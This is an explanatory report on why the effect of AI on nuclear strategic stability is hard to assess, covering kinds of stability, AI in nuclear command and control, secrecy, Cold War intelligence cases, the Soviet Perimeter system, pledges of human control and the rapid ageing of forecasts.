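# Why it is hard to assess how AI affects nuclear stability, and how analysts try

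## What an assessment of AI and nuclear stability has to find out

Strategic stability is a situation in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Governments have pursued it since the Cold War through treaties and choices about which weapons to build and where to put them. Since the late 2010s, a growing number of researchers have asked how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect it. AI here means software for tasks that people used to think required human intelligence. Most AI today relies on machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

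Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted in June 2025 that all nine are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI. Analysts disagree about whether this combination makes nuclear war more or less likely, and the disagreement is hard to settle.

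### Deterrence and the kinds of stability

A state deters an attack by convincing a rival that attacking would bring it more harm than gain. Between nuclear powers, that harm is retaliation, so deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States get it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them around on mobile launchers (vehicles that carry and fire a missile), burying them in hardened silos, or having a great many. Counterforce threatens this capability by attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them, to prevent or limit retaliation.

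If two rivals can each disarm the other by striking first, each has a reason to strike in a crisis even if it wants no war, because waiting might mean losing its forces. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, which makes waiting seem even more dangerous. If both can retaliate whatever happens, this pressure disappears, because neither gains by striking first or loses by waiting. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on the economist Thomas Schelling, traces this idea of mutual vulnerability to him and his colleagues around 1960. By 1969, when Washington and Moscow began negotiating limits on their forces, it had become the standard view. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*, the test of stability was whether each side could still deliver an overwhelming retaliatory strike after suffering a large attack.

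Even in the Cold War, when analysts had only two large arsenals to compare, deciding how much retaliation was enough took judgement. In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, Chrzanowski (1991) looked at the arms cuts then under negotiation. He assumed unfavourable conditions for the United States, with its forces at ordinary readiness and its land-based missiles unable to launch promptly. About 2,500 weapons would still have reached their targets. He compared this with a list of some 6,000 Soviet installations and guessed that half of their total value lay in the most important 1,500, so the force looked sufficient. But he thought such studies were useful mainly for exposing their assumptions, such as how ready forces would be or what a state must threaten in order to deter.

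Specialists divide stability into three kinds. First-strike stability depends on the forces themselves. In Chrzanowski's account, analysts compare the outcomes of a nuclear exchange when each side strikes first, and the wider the gap between them, the greater the instability. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to escalate or strike first during a confrontation. That pressure can come from fear, haste or a misread signal as well as from the balance of weapons. Arms-race stability is the absence of strong incentives to build more or new weapons in response to a rival.

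Usage varies. Karpavičiūtė (2019), in *Strategic Stability*, treats the three as separate but connected, whereas Pollack, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, used "crisis stability" and "first-strike stability" interchangeably in a 2017 talk. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) uses a narrow definition that combines crisis stability and arms-race stability. A Carnegie Endowment chapter (2013) criticizes people who want to redefine the term for never settling on a single replacement. Two assessments of AI can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they measure different things.

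They can also reach opposite verdicts because one measure may help one kind of stability and harm another. Imagine two rivals that each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, all in silos. An attacker that wants to aim two warheads at every silo needs 2,000 and has only 1,000, so it cannot disarm the other side. Now suppose a treaty cuts each side to 50 missiles with ten warheads apiece. Each side's total falls from 1,000 warheads to 500, which is good for arms-race stability. But an attacker can now aim two warheads at every enemy silo with just ten missiles and keep the other 40, so first-strike stability is far worse. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) argues that this was true of the real US and Soviet arsenals as well, in that the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more than the count, and cuts alone could make things worse.

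The amount of a technology can matter as much as the type. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that a modest missile defence could stop an accidental launch without undermining first-strike stability, but the first phase of the system the US was then planning seemed to exceed that level. Likewise, an assessment of whether AI is stabilising has to specify which AI, what it is used for, and how much of it is used.

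### Where AI can enter

The obvious place to look is NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications: the people and systems that warn of attack, support decisions and carry orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) casts the net a little wider. It reports on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, who sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight functions:

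- Research and development: simulating nuclear explosions and the ageing and safety of warheads.
- Situation monitoring: collecting and combining data from sensors, including early warning of missile launches.
- Decision-making: supporting conferences among military leaders and advising the president or other commanders.
- Planning: drafting and checking operational plans and targeting procedures.
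- Communications: routing messages and orders, and strengthening or changing the pathways they take.
- Diagnostics and maintenance: monitoring equipment and predicting faults.
- Force management: training, logistics, force planning and deployment.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions about nuclear use, with anything from sturdier communications to a fully automated launch authority.

The danger varies greatly across this list, and sometimes within one entry. Austin Long, a former strategic-stability official on the US Joint Staff, made this point in a paper that the Federation of American Scientists published with its report. He placed logistics and maintenance among the safest uses. In force direction, he saw little risk in software that finds a working radio path for an order, but a lot in software that reassigns missiles to targets in the middle of a war. Decision aids become riskier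 as they do more. The US president already has a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions. A tablet with the same pages might change little, but one that predicts what the president wants to know changes more, and one that recommends a course of action changes still more.

A complete inventory of AI in nuclear forces would still miss much of AI's effect on nuclear stability. SIPRI concentrated on AI outside those forces and singled out two uses. The first is in decision-support systems, which organise information, predict events or recommend actions to a human decision-maker. Even a system that only organises information can present it in a way that pushes a commander towards an escalatory conclusion. The second is autonomy in conventional weapons and sensors with counterforce potential, which might find and destroy nuclear forces. Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment.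 US early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles with either kind of warhead, so a state might mistake an attack on its conventional forces for the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that far more ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could do so. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, worries that leaders in a crisis may not know that AI shaped the information they are given.

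### Four questions, asked in order

McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, studied American, Russian and Chinese forces for the US State Department. They started from the assumption that the details would decide the matter: how countries try to apply AI, how well they succeed and how they perceive their rivals' systems. To these one has to add what states do as a result, since a perception that changes nobody's behaviour cannot start a war. An assessment then has four questions to answer in turn:

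1. What has a state fielded?
2. What can the fielded system do?
3. What do rivals believe about it?
4. How will they act on that belief?

Analysts disagree even about whether AI is already used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. Six months later, the Federation of American Scientists reported that AI was already in parts of NC3. They may disagree partly because they define AI differently. For example, in the late 1950s the United States built a computer network that combined radar tracks of incoming bombers and assigned fighters to meet them. McDonnell and colleagues count it as AI by the standards of its day, though few people would call it AI now.

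A mistake early in an assessment affects the conclusions that depend on it. Suppose a state adds machine learning to its early-warning system to give watch officers a second opinion, but outside analysts conclude that the software has replaced the officers. The analysts will estimate how often the software alone raises a false alarm, which is a poor guide to how the software and officers perform together. They will then assume that the rival fears a launch by machine, and predict that it will put its own missiles on higher alert. Each step follows from the one before, but because the first is mistaken, the forecast will be wrong, or right only by luck.

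Doubt accumulates even when no step is plainly mistaken, so an analyst can be fairly confident in each answer and still doubt that all of them are right. If each of the four answers has an 80 per cent chance of being right, provided that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent.

An analyst who correctly assesses a state's AI capability still has to find out what its rivals believe about it. Shanahan warned that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising, so a system that does not exist may matter if a rival believes it does. The analyst also has to repeat the assessment as states react to each other. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the less confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the more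 willing it will be to use AI in dangerous ways. A state's reaction to its rival's technology thus helps determine what that state fields next.

### Why the record does not settle it

In many fields a researcher could skip this chain of reasoning and compare how many wars occurred with the technology and without it. That isn't possible here, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever used nuclear weapons against each other. Such an exchange has been possible for about 77 years, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. If the yearly probability of an exchange were a constant *p*, the chance of getting through all 77 years without one would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. That is 93 per cent for a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, and 21 per cent for a yearly risk of 2 per cent. So 77 years without an exchange are not enough to rule out either risk, even though one is twenty times the other.

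The influence of AI is even harder to detect because its use in nuclear systems is so recent. Suppose that AI doubled the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 2. The chance of five years without one would drop from 95 per cent to 90, and probably nobody would notice. If a war did come, AI would be one of several possible causes. Others include the expiry of the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, the growth of China's arsenal, and Russia's long war in Ukraine, which it has fought under the cover of nuclear threats.

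Analysts could study near misses instead of wars, but there have been few. The Carnegie Moscow Center mentions several occasions after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 when one superpower mistakenly believed that the other was attacking it with missiles. The best known is the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Analysts also disagree about what these episodes prove. Horowitz observes that people who think luck got the world through the Cold War will see any added complexity in nuclear systems as a danger, while those who credit careful planning and training will think the accident risks of AI are manageable.

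The shortage of cases is a problem for AI developers as well as analysts. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train early-warning software on simulated attacks, for lack of real ones, and that this raises the risk of error. Long is less worried. He notes that the United States has plenty of data from past missile launches, and he considers the added risk of a false alarm modest compared with the risk from today's partly automated system. Both may be right, because data from test launches can train a program to recognize a missile, but not a large attack or a crisis in which an enemy is trying to fool the sensors, where a mistake would matter most.

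### The case for harm and the case for benefit

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, concludes that there isn't enough evidence to assess empirically how AI affects nuclear stability, and that even a weak empirical claim is hard to support. He thinks one can make a logical case on either side.

AI could undermine nuclear stability by making states fear for their deterrents, even if no machine can launch missiles by itself. It could combine data from drones, satellites and undersea sensors quickly enough to track forces that used to be safe in hiding, and accurate conventional weapons could then threaten them. A state that doubts its ability to strike back has reason to adopt launch on warning, a posture in which it can fire missiles on signs of an incoming attack, before it lands, or to let junior commanders fire without fresh orders. AI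 also speeds up conventional war, so leaders have less time to think when their nuclear forces are ready to fire sooner. Warning software has no real attacks to learn from, and the officers who use it are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Each government could act in ways it considers prudent and still contribute to a war that none of them wanted.

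Those who expect AI to help stability argue that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want control over escalation, so both have strong motives to avoid the uses that worry critics. Where they do adopt AI, it could make war less likely. Recognizing a launch or a false alarm faster gives a leader more time to decide, and software does not get tired or angry. McDonnell and colleagues add that AI could make warheads safer and more secure and help nuclear forces survive an attack, which would strengthen deterrence. Those forces would remain hard to hunt, mostly for reasons unrelated to algorithms, such as launchers moving while a strike is on its way and small undersea drones running short of power. Even a rapid conventional defeat need not lead to the unexpected use of nuclear weapons, because war plans already allow for it.

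The two cases differ on how far military caution can be relied on. Much of the evidence for caution is American. In 2016 the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 for nuclear missions, and in 2022 the Pentagon committed itself to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. But the United States has large and varied forces, which make it easier to be careful. Russia has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and Horowitz concedes that this is a large exception to the argument from caution. He expects states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. SIPRI similarly judges that large, diverse arsenals will probably stay survivable in the near term, while small ones may become more exposed. On this evidence, the case for benefit is strongest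 for the states with the most secure arsenals and weakest for those that feel vulnerable and have few weapons.

The balance may also shift over time. Horowitz expects operators to trust a new technology too much at first, so a warning officer might accept a machine's mistake. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little even though it has improved, and the officer might ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm.

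## What nuclear and AI secrecy hides from analysts

An assessment has to begin with which systems a state has fielded. Someone knows this for every system in service, but few of those people are free to disclose it. Secrecy covers nuclear forces, military AI and the work of AI companies, and each of these three layers excludes different people.

### Who can see what

Governments have long kept their nuclear plans and their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems secret, because an enemy who knew how warnings and orders travel could try to block them. Only the commanders, planners and contractors who need a given part of the system can see it. The meaning of NC3 also varies by country. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, SIPRI, 2025) reports that in China the term refers mainly to the software of command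 systems, while the American definition covers all the infrastructure for warning, planning, deciding and directing forces. Counts of AI uses in Chinese and American NC3 would therefore not be comparable if each followed its own country's definition.

Military AI outside the nuclear forces, such as software for finding missile launchers, is classified separately, so a clearance for nuclear plans does not give access to it. The United States protects its most sensitive work through special access programmes, each with its own short list of people. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), by the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green and the former Joint Staff official Austin Long, describes how this limits what officials know. The Defense Department has a few "super-users" who can see all of its programmes, but they may have no access to those of the intelligence agencies, and many intelligence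 officials lack access to the Defense Department's. The handful of people who see everything are senior and have little time to think about it. Even in classified wargames, many players know only that they should assume a secret capability works, and one American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust".

Governments ran the research that produced nuclear weapons, but private companies build the most advanced AI models and hold the newest secrets. Their staff see models and results before any official does, and officials may never see them. Knowledge is also split by profession. At the Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026, participants complained that policymakers often do not understand what current models can do and that developers often do not understand how nuclear forces operate.

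All this limits what officials know about their own side. They know less about a rival, because they depend on what their spies, satellites and intercepts reveal, and agencies restrict access to that too. Even a cleared official may therefore struggle to answer the question an outside analyst would most like to ask, which is how the two sides' secret abilities compare.

### What the nine states have made public

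Su and colleagues reviewed official statements and expert writing from all nine nuclear-armed states. Their findings, as of October 2025, show that analysts have little information to work with.

| State | What officials have said about AI and nuclear decisions | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions | Which actions count as critical |
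| United Kingdom | Joined a 2022 paper with France and the US on human control; said in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive applications | Whether its NC3 already uses AI |
| France | Joined the same paper; a defence ethics committee called in 2025 for clear chains of responsibility wherever the armed forces use AI | How this applies to nuclear forces |
| China | President Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 on human control of nuclear decisions | Whether AI processes data from its growing network of warning sensors |
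| Russia | No clear official position, though the commander of its missile forces called replacing a human in the launch decision "currently impractical" in December 2024 | Which routine tasks his forces are automating |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 international blueprint that includes human control of nuclear decisions | How it would apply the principle |
| India | No clear official position; retired officers argue for human oversight | Whether the government agrees with them |
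| Israel | No clear official position, and a policy of silence about its nuclear weapons | Almost everything |
| North Korea | No clear official position | Almost everything |

Nearly all of these statements are promises about what a machine will not do in the decision to launch. They leave out how machines are already used in warning, planning and communications. Su and colleagues found that many nuclear-armed states had explored AI for early warning, but could not link this work directly to the warning systems that China and India are building.

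Even a public statement of nuclear policy can leave it unclear whether a launch would be automated. In 2022 North Korea declared that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". In a November 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman takes this as a possible sign of interest in full automation. The declaration could also refer to a standing order to officers, with no computer involved.

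The United States publishes the most but still leaves much vague. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would adopt AI in a "tailored" way to improve awareness and speed up human decisions. Long's paper for the Federation of American Scientists is more concrete, reporting that machine learning does much of the first sorting of American satellite images. Planners use those images to choose targets for both nuclear and conventional weapons, so AI already contributes to nuclear planning, whether or not anyone counts it as part of NC3.

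Scharre and Depp (2026) give the most recent account of American priorities in a June 2026 interview, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They describe nuclear uses of AI as "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on some of them, such as cybersecurity for NC3, but the department has concentrated on ordinary planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran. The interview is good evidence of the department's priorities but weaker evidence about any single programme, since a small classified project could go ahead without being a priority. Scharre and Depp also cite China's 2024 agreement as modest progress, but the agreement is only a promise and gives analysts no information about China's equipment.

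### Conceal or reveal

States have good reason to hide some of their best military technology, which makes the public record misleading in a predictable way. Suppose a state discovers how to track its rival's missile submarines. If it keeps the discovery secret, the method will probably work in a war, but it cannot deter a rival who does not know about it. If the state announces the discovery without proof, the rival may think it is bluffing. If it offers proof, the rival will believe it and look for the weakness that made tracking possible. Once the rival builds quieter submarines or changes their routes, the state loses both the military advantage and the deterrent.

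In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. Then a spy ring gave the secret away. Green and Long write that the Soviets adapted, and that the Americans needed years to recover some of the tracking ability they had lost.

Scholars used to conclude that states rarely gain from revealing secret military abilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that revealing them can benefit a state in a long peacetime rivalry. They expect the choice to depend on whether the state could replace a lost ability and how well the rival could respond. Their 2017 article gives an example at each extreme. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, an American programme called CANOPY WING aimed to disrupt the Soviet command system, including control of nuclear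 forces. The flaws it exploited were easy to fix and the advantage was hard to replace, so Washington had good reason to hide it. In 1983, however, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air-defence radio. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was unlikely to change its procedures quickly.

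A state can sometimes get around the dilemma through deception. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false information about how. As of 1988, the CIA had seen no sign of a Soviet countermeasure. In *Article Review 145*, a review of *Conceal or Reveal?*, Holmes (2020) thinks this option deserves more attention. He suggests that a navy might demonstrate its ability to hit distant ships while keeping the details of the missile and its sensors secret.

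*Conceal or Reveal?* reports that the theory's predictions fit the history of American anti-submarine warfare, but this is a narrow test because it is one long case involving one pair of rivals. Still, the problem for analysts follows from only part of the theory. If states tend to hide abilities that are hard to replace and easy to counter, those abilities will be missing from public sources more often than others. Software for finding hidden missiles would often fit this description. If it worked by spotting a habit, such as a launcher crew reporting by radio at fixed times, the rival could defeat it by ordering the crew to change its schedule.

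Analysts can infer very little from a lack of public evidence about the abilities most dangerous to a second-strike force, because states are likely to hide them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has a certain tracking method, and a 90 per cent chance that it would hide the method if it had it. Finding no public trace should lower her estimate only to about 47 per cent. The absence of evidence is more informative about weapons that states rarely hide, such as tanks. If the chance of hiding were 20 per cent, finding no trace should lower the same initial estimate to about 17 per cent.

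### What outside analysts missed in the Cold War

Declassified files show how wrong well-informed outsiders can be. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, compared what analysts believed about the hunt for Soviet nuclear forces with what later became public. In the 1950s, most strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the US Air Force, thought the United States could not locate Soviet bomber bases. But American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and used their accounts to map military sites. Spy planes and, from 1960, satellites supplied the rest. Two RAND analysts, Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall, knew about this intelligence. Marshall complained in 1960 that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences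 who knew better.

The US Navy was already following many Soviet missile submarines when sceptics argued that the Americans could not find targets that moved. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it inconceivable that anyone could secretly trail a whole fleet of these submarines for long. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. Microphones on the seabed could pick them up from hundreds of miles away, because sound travels through one layer of deep water with little loss. The microphones gave only a rough position, so aircraft and quiet American submarines then searched the area, and one of the submarines might follow its target for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet ones they were trailing.

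The advantage shrank in the 1970s, when new Soviet missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. Those waters were defended, and too shallow for the long-distance listening. The Americans responded with listening equipment that ships could tow or lay closer to the Soviet coast, and reportedly with taps on Soviet naval cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled being confident that the fleet could seriously damage the Soviet missile-submarine force at very short notice. No war tested this, but his recollection and the collisions are strong evidence that outsiders had underestimated the navy.

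The evidence on mobile missiles is much thinner. When the Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 in 1985, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons, and the official requirement was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them. A history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, devotes two pages to the agency's part in the effort, but censors have blacked out both. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green infer that the NSA could probably have located the launchers, because they travelled with fuel tankers, guards and a command vehicle that had to communicate by radio, and the agency had broken some Soviet codes. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, points out how often the paper relies on words like "likely" and "could have". The paper shows that the Americans tried hard and had plausible means,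 but not how well they did. Long and Green also take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any time, since the Soviets had hardened their silos and learned to launch within minutes.

The best-known public evidence on hunting mobile missiles comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers and could not confirm that it had destroyed any. Many analysts have taken this as proof that mobile missiles are safe. Long and Green consider it a poor comparison, because American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand and the Iraqis sent orders by courier and landline, leaving little to intercept. Because failed hunts in open war become well known while successful ones in peacetime may stay classified, analysts who learn from the public cases will tend to think that hiding is easier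 than it is.

### Perimeter, a system still in dispute

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, it came into service in 1985 and became an open secret in 1993. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, the journalist David Hoffman says the Americans knew nothing about it when the Soviets built it. For years, then, American assessments lacked an important fact about Soviet retaliation.

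Accounts still differ on how Perimeter works. Long calls it semi-automated, meaning that once someone had switched it on and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch with no further action by the leadership. Rehman describes a system that bypasses the normal chain of command and passes authority downward. Hoffman says the Soviets considered and rejected a fully automatic version called Dead Hand, whereas other writers use that name for Perimeter itself. These accounts are compatible if a crew in a bunker makes the final decision. But analysts need to know whether a human still has to choose, and outsiders cannot inspect the bunker to find out.

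Perimeter's purpose is also uncertain, because a retaliation system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Hoffman suggests that the Soviets kept it secret because they feared the Americans would try to disable it, and that they wanted to give their own leaders more time. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow whatever happens has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, even if the enemy doesn't know the system exists. If so, Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, despite how dangerous it sounds.

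Much of the public account of Perimeter comes from Hoffman and a few former Soviet officers, and Hoffman admitted that details were hard to find. Russia has reportedly kept the system. Basic facts about it remain in doubt more than forty years after it entered service, even though the state that built it has collapsed. A modern equivalent could be harder to assess, because a state could change how much it leaves to the machine by updating the software.

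### The 1949 test and the problem of detecting AI

The Soviet Union did not announce its first nuclear test in August 1949. As Rehman recounts in his Modern War Institute essay, American and British weather aircraft found evidence of it over the following days and weeks by collecting radioactive particles from the air with paper filters. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment notes in a paper published by the Federation of American Scientists that some analysts wondered whether the particles came from a radiological accident instead, and that President Truman seems to have still doubted well after 1949 that the Soviets had the bomb.

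An AI breakthrough may leave no evidence for intelligence agencies to collect. Rehman and Panda mainly have in mind superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task, and both think rivals might not recognise it when it arrived. More modest advances that would affect nuclear stability can also be hard to detect. If engineers developed better software for finding missile launchers in satellite images, they could run it on existing computers and use it with existing satellites. A rival would see no change in the satellites or their orbits.

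Training large AI models takes big data centres full of specialised chips, but Panda explains why analysts cannot assess AI by counting chips the way they assess bomb programmes by counting nuclear material. Physics determines roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium a weapon needs, so inspectors can define a significant quantity and look for it. Nobody can set such a threshold for computing power, because what a model can do depends as much on its data, its design and how its developers trained it as on that power. Analysts who find a data centre can tell that someone is trying to build AI, but little about what they have built.

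Analysts in 1949 also had a definite event to argue about, the first Soviet nuclear test. AI tends to spread through an armed force by gradual improvement, so two honest observers might disagree by years about when the same capability arrived.

### Pledges of human control

Outsiders cannot see the systems, and states' promises to keep humans in control are also hard to check, partly because states have not defined what they are promising. A person "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. Su and colleagues find that states have no agreed definition of either term or of "human control". Herbert Lin of Stanford University, whom Rehman cites, observes that the promises often do not specify whether they cover the assessment of early-warning data or recommendations about targets. A state could therefore claim to have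 kept its promise even if software decided whether an attack was under way and the president had two minutes to respond.

Even with better definitions, verification would remain a problem. Inspectors can count missiles and silos because these are large and take time to build or move. Whether an officer or a program makes a decision depends on code and procedures inside a command post. To check, an inspector would need to see how orders travel and what conditions the software requires, which is the information an enemy would want for an attack. The state could also change the code after the inspector left, or keep an automatic mode to switch on only in a crisis.

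A government might keep its pledge of human control and still lose that control in practice. If officers see a program give correct answers for years, automation bias may lead them to approve whatever it recommends. An inspector would find a human with full authority to refuse. To learn whether that person would ever refuse, the inspector would have to watch the crew respond to a realistic false alarm. No state is likely to invite a rival to such an exercise.

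Some experts whom Su and colleagues quote therefore say that pledges of human control offer an illusion of safety unless they come with measurable standards. Officials from states without nuclear weapons have also objected that such pledges might make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate. The United States dropped a sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking other states' support.

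The pledges may still do some good. Officers and engineers inside a government can cite them when someone proposes automating too much, and a leader caught breaking a public promise would face some consequences. But a pledge is evidence only of what a government wants others to believe, and perhaps of what it intends, so analysts still need knowledge of the system itself.

### What analysts infer from open sources

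Most outside assessments draw on public procurement notices, technical papers, budgets and official statements. Each provides somewhat different information from what the analyst needs.

A procurement notice shows what an armed force wants to buy, but the supplier may never deliver a working product, or the buyer may use it for something the notice did not mention. General-purpose software is especially hard to track because a command that buys an AI tool for office work could later use it for planning without a new contract. Sales material has the same limits. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* cites an unclassified trade-show presentation on the concealed tags that American special forces use to track valuable objects. The presentation is good evidence that the tags exist, but Long and Green could not establish whether anyone had put one on a missile launcher.

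Technical papers show what researchers are interested in and sometimes what they can do in a laboratory, but they also reflect what their authors want. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The report argues for buying a road-mobile missile because AI and new sensors may expose American missile submarines. Missing papers are also hard to interpret. Researchers may have stopped publishing on a subject because it led nowhere, or because their government classified it.

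Budgets are weaker evidence than they look, because states can hide spending and spending does not guarantee results. In the 1980s the United States spent heavily in secret on a stealthy drone meant to track Soviet mobile missiles in real time. An analyst with only the public budget would have missed the programme, while one who saw the secret figures might have concluded that Soviet launchers were in great danger. In fact, the Cold War ended before the drone was ready, and the Pentagon cancelled it. Its technology contributed to later aircraft, including one that was not publicly known until 2009.

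Official statements can be deliberately misleading. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken explains that a state may reveal part of a new capability so that rivals waste money defending against something they only half understand. He sees this in Chinese and Russian disclosures, and he advises American planners to think about what to reveal and when. Displays of equipment can also mislead. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns visibly on deck and looked more formidable than American ships, which kept better weapons hidden inside the hull.

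Analysts try to compensate for secrecy by comparing sources, but this helps only if the sources are independent. Su and colleagues write that the BrahMos missiles India fired at Pakistan in May 2025 had AI-based guidance and target recognition, citing an article published by a Pakistani research institute. The institute may be right, but it has an interest in presenting Indian weapons as dangerous, and later reports that only repeat its claim add no evidence. Analysts have to trace each claim to whoever first had reason to know it, and often they can get no further than an anonymous official or a manufacturer's brochure.

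### What states could safely disclose

States could tell each other much more without exposing a weakness. Green and Long's reasoning suggests that they could share facts an enemy could not use to defeat a system. They would need to keep secret a warning algorithm's design, its training data and the links that carry its output, because an enemy who knew them could try to fool the system or cut it off. They could usually disclose a rule that two officers must confirm an alarm using separate sensors, provided they kept the sensors' blind spots secret.

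Some governments already publish parts of their procedures for nuclear decisions. India announced in 2003 that only a political council could authorise nuclear use, with an executive council to advise it. The United States has described which officials approve nuclear plans and how commanders propose targets. Either could add which of these steps AI may and may not assist with, who must approve a change, and how operators would switch a tool off. States could also publish how they test such software, including whether they test the officers and the program together, without giving the results. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states begin by telling each other which features of AI systems they find most destabilising, which would not require any state to describe its own equipment.

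They also suggest an early ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, reasoning that probably no state operates one yet. Russia's Poseidon torpedo would be an obvious obstacle. Many aircraft and drones can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, so the ban might have to cover them too. Otherwise, states could evade it by calling a system conventional.

A rival could not verify most of these disclosures, but analysts could still use them. A government that publishes a detailed procedure has to train people to follow it, and former officers, leaked documents and officials at unofficial dialogues may later confirm or contradict it. Hardly any evidence could contradict a bare promise of human control, because it is so vague.

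## How fast AI changes and how quickly assessments age

Even a full and honest disclosure describes a system as it was on one date. A missile silo will probably look much the same in ten years, but AI can change a great deal between the research for a study and its publication, and more before the next author cites it. Analysts therefore need to know how old the evidence behind a claim is, and whether the claim depends on something that has since changed.

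### A forecast from 2018

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, written for RAND, Geist and Lohn (2018) drew on workshops held in May and June 2017 to consider what would happen by 2040 if AI stagnated, advanced substantially, or became superintelligent. They thought the first and last cases had little to do with nuclear strategy, because stagnation would leave nuclear security much as it was and a superintelligence would either save humanity or destroy it. They concentrated on substantial advances that left AI fallible and worse than people at some things. AI might reach that level through steady progress or through a sudden jump, which they called a limited breakout, but they expected the results for nuclear security to be much the same either way.

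Geist and Lohn's account of the technology began to age almost at once. Their last workshop took place on 9 June 2017. Three days later, researchers at Google posted *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Geist and Lohn's examples are mostly image classifiers and game-playing programs. They noted that the AI company DeepMind was working on StarCraft, a computer game of war and logistics, and thought it reasonable to expect that an AI could play parts of military wargames better than people by 2040. DeepMind's program reached StarCraft's top league in 2019.

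Their reasons for setting superintelligence aside have also weakened. They reported that most AI experts did not see it as imminent or inevitable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that many people now expect AI to match the most competent humans at most mental tasks within a decade, and that a few think it already does. This does not show that superintelligence is close. But Geist and Lohn considered only its effects once it existed, whereas Rendall and colleagues also consider the years before. A state that expects its rival to build superintelligence first may fear for its deterrent, even if nobody ever builds it.

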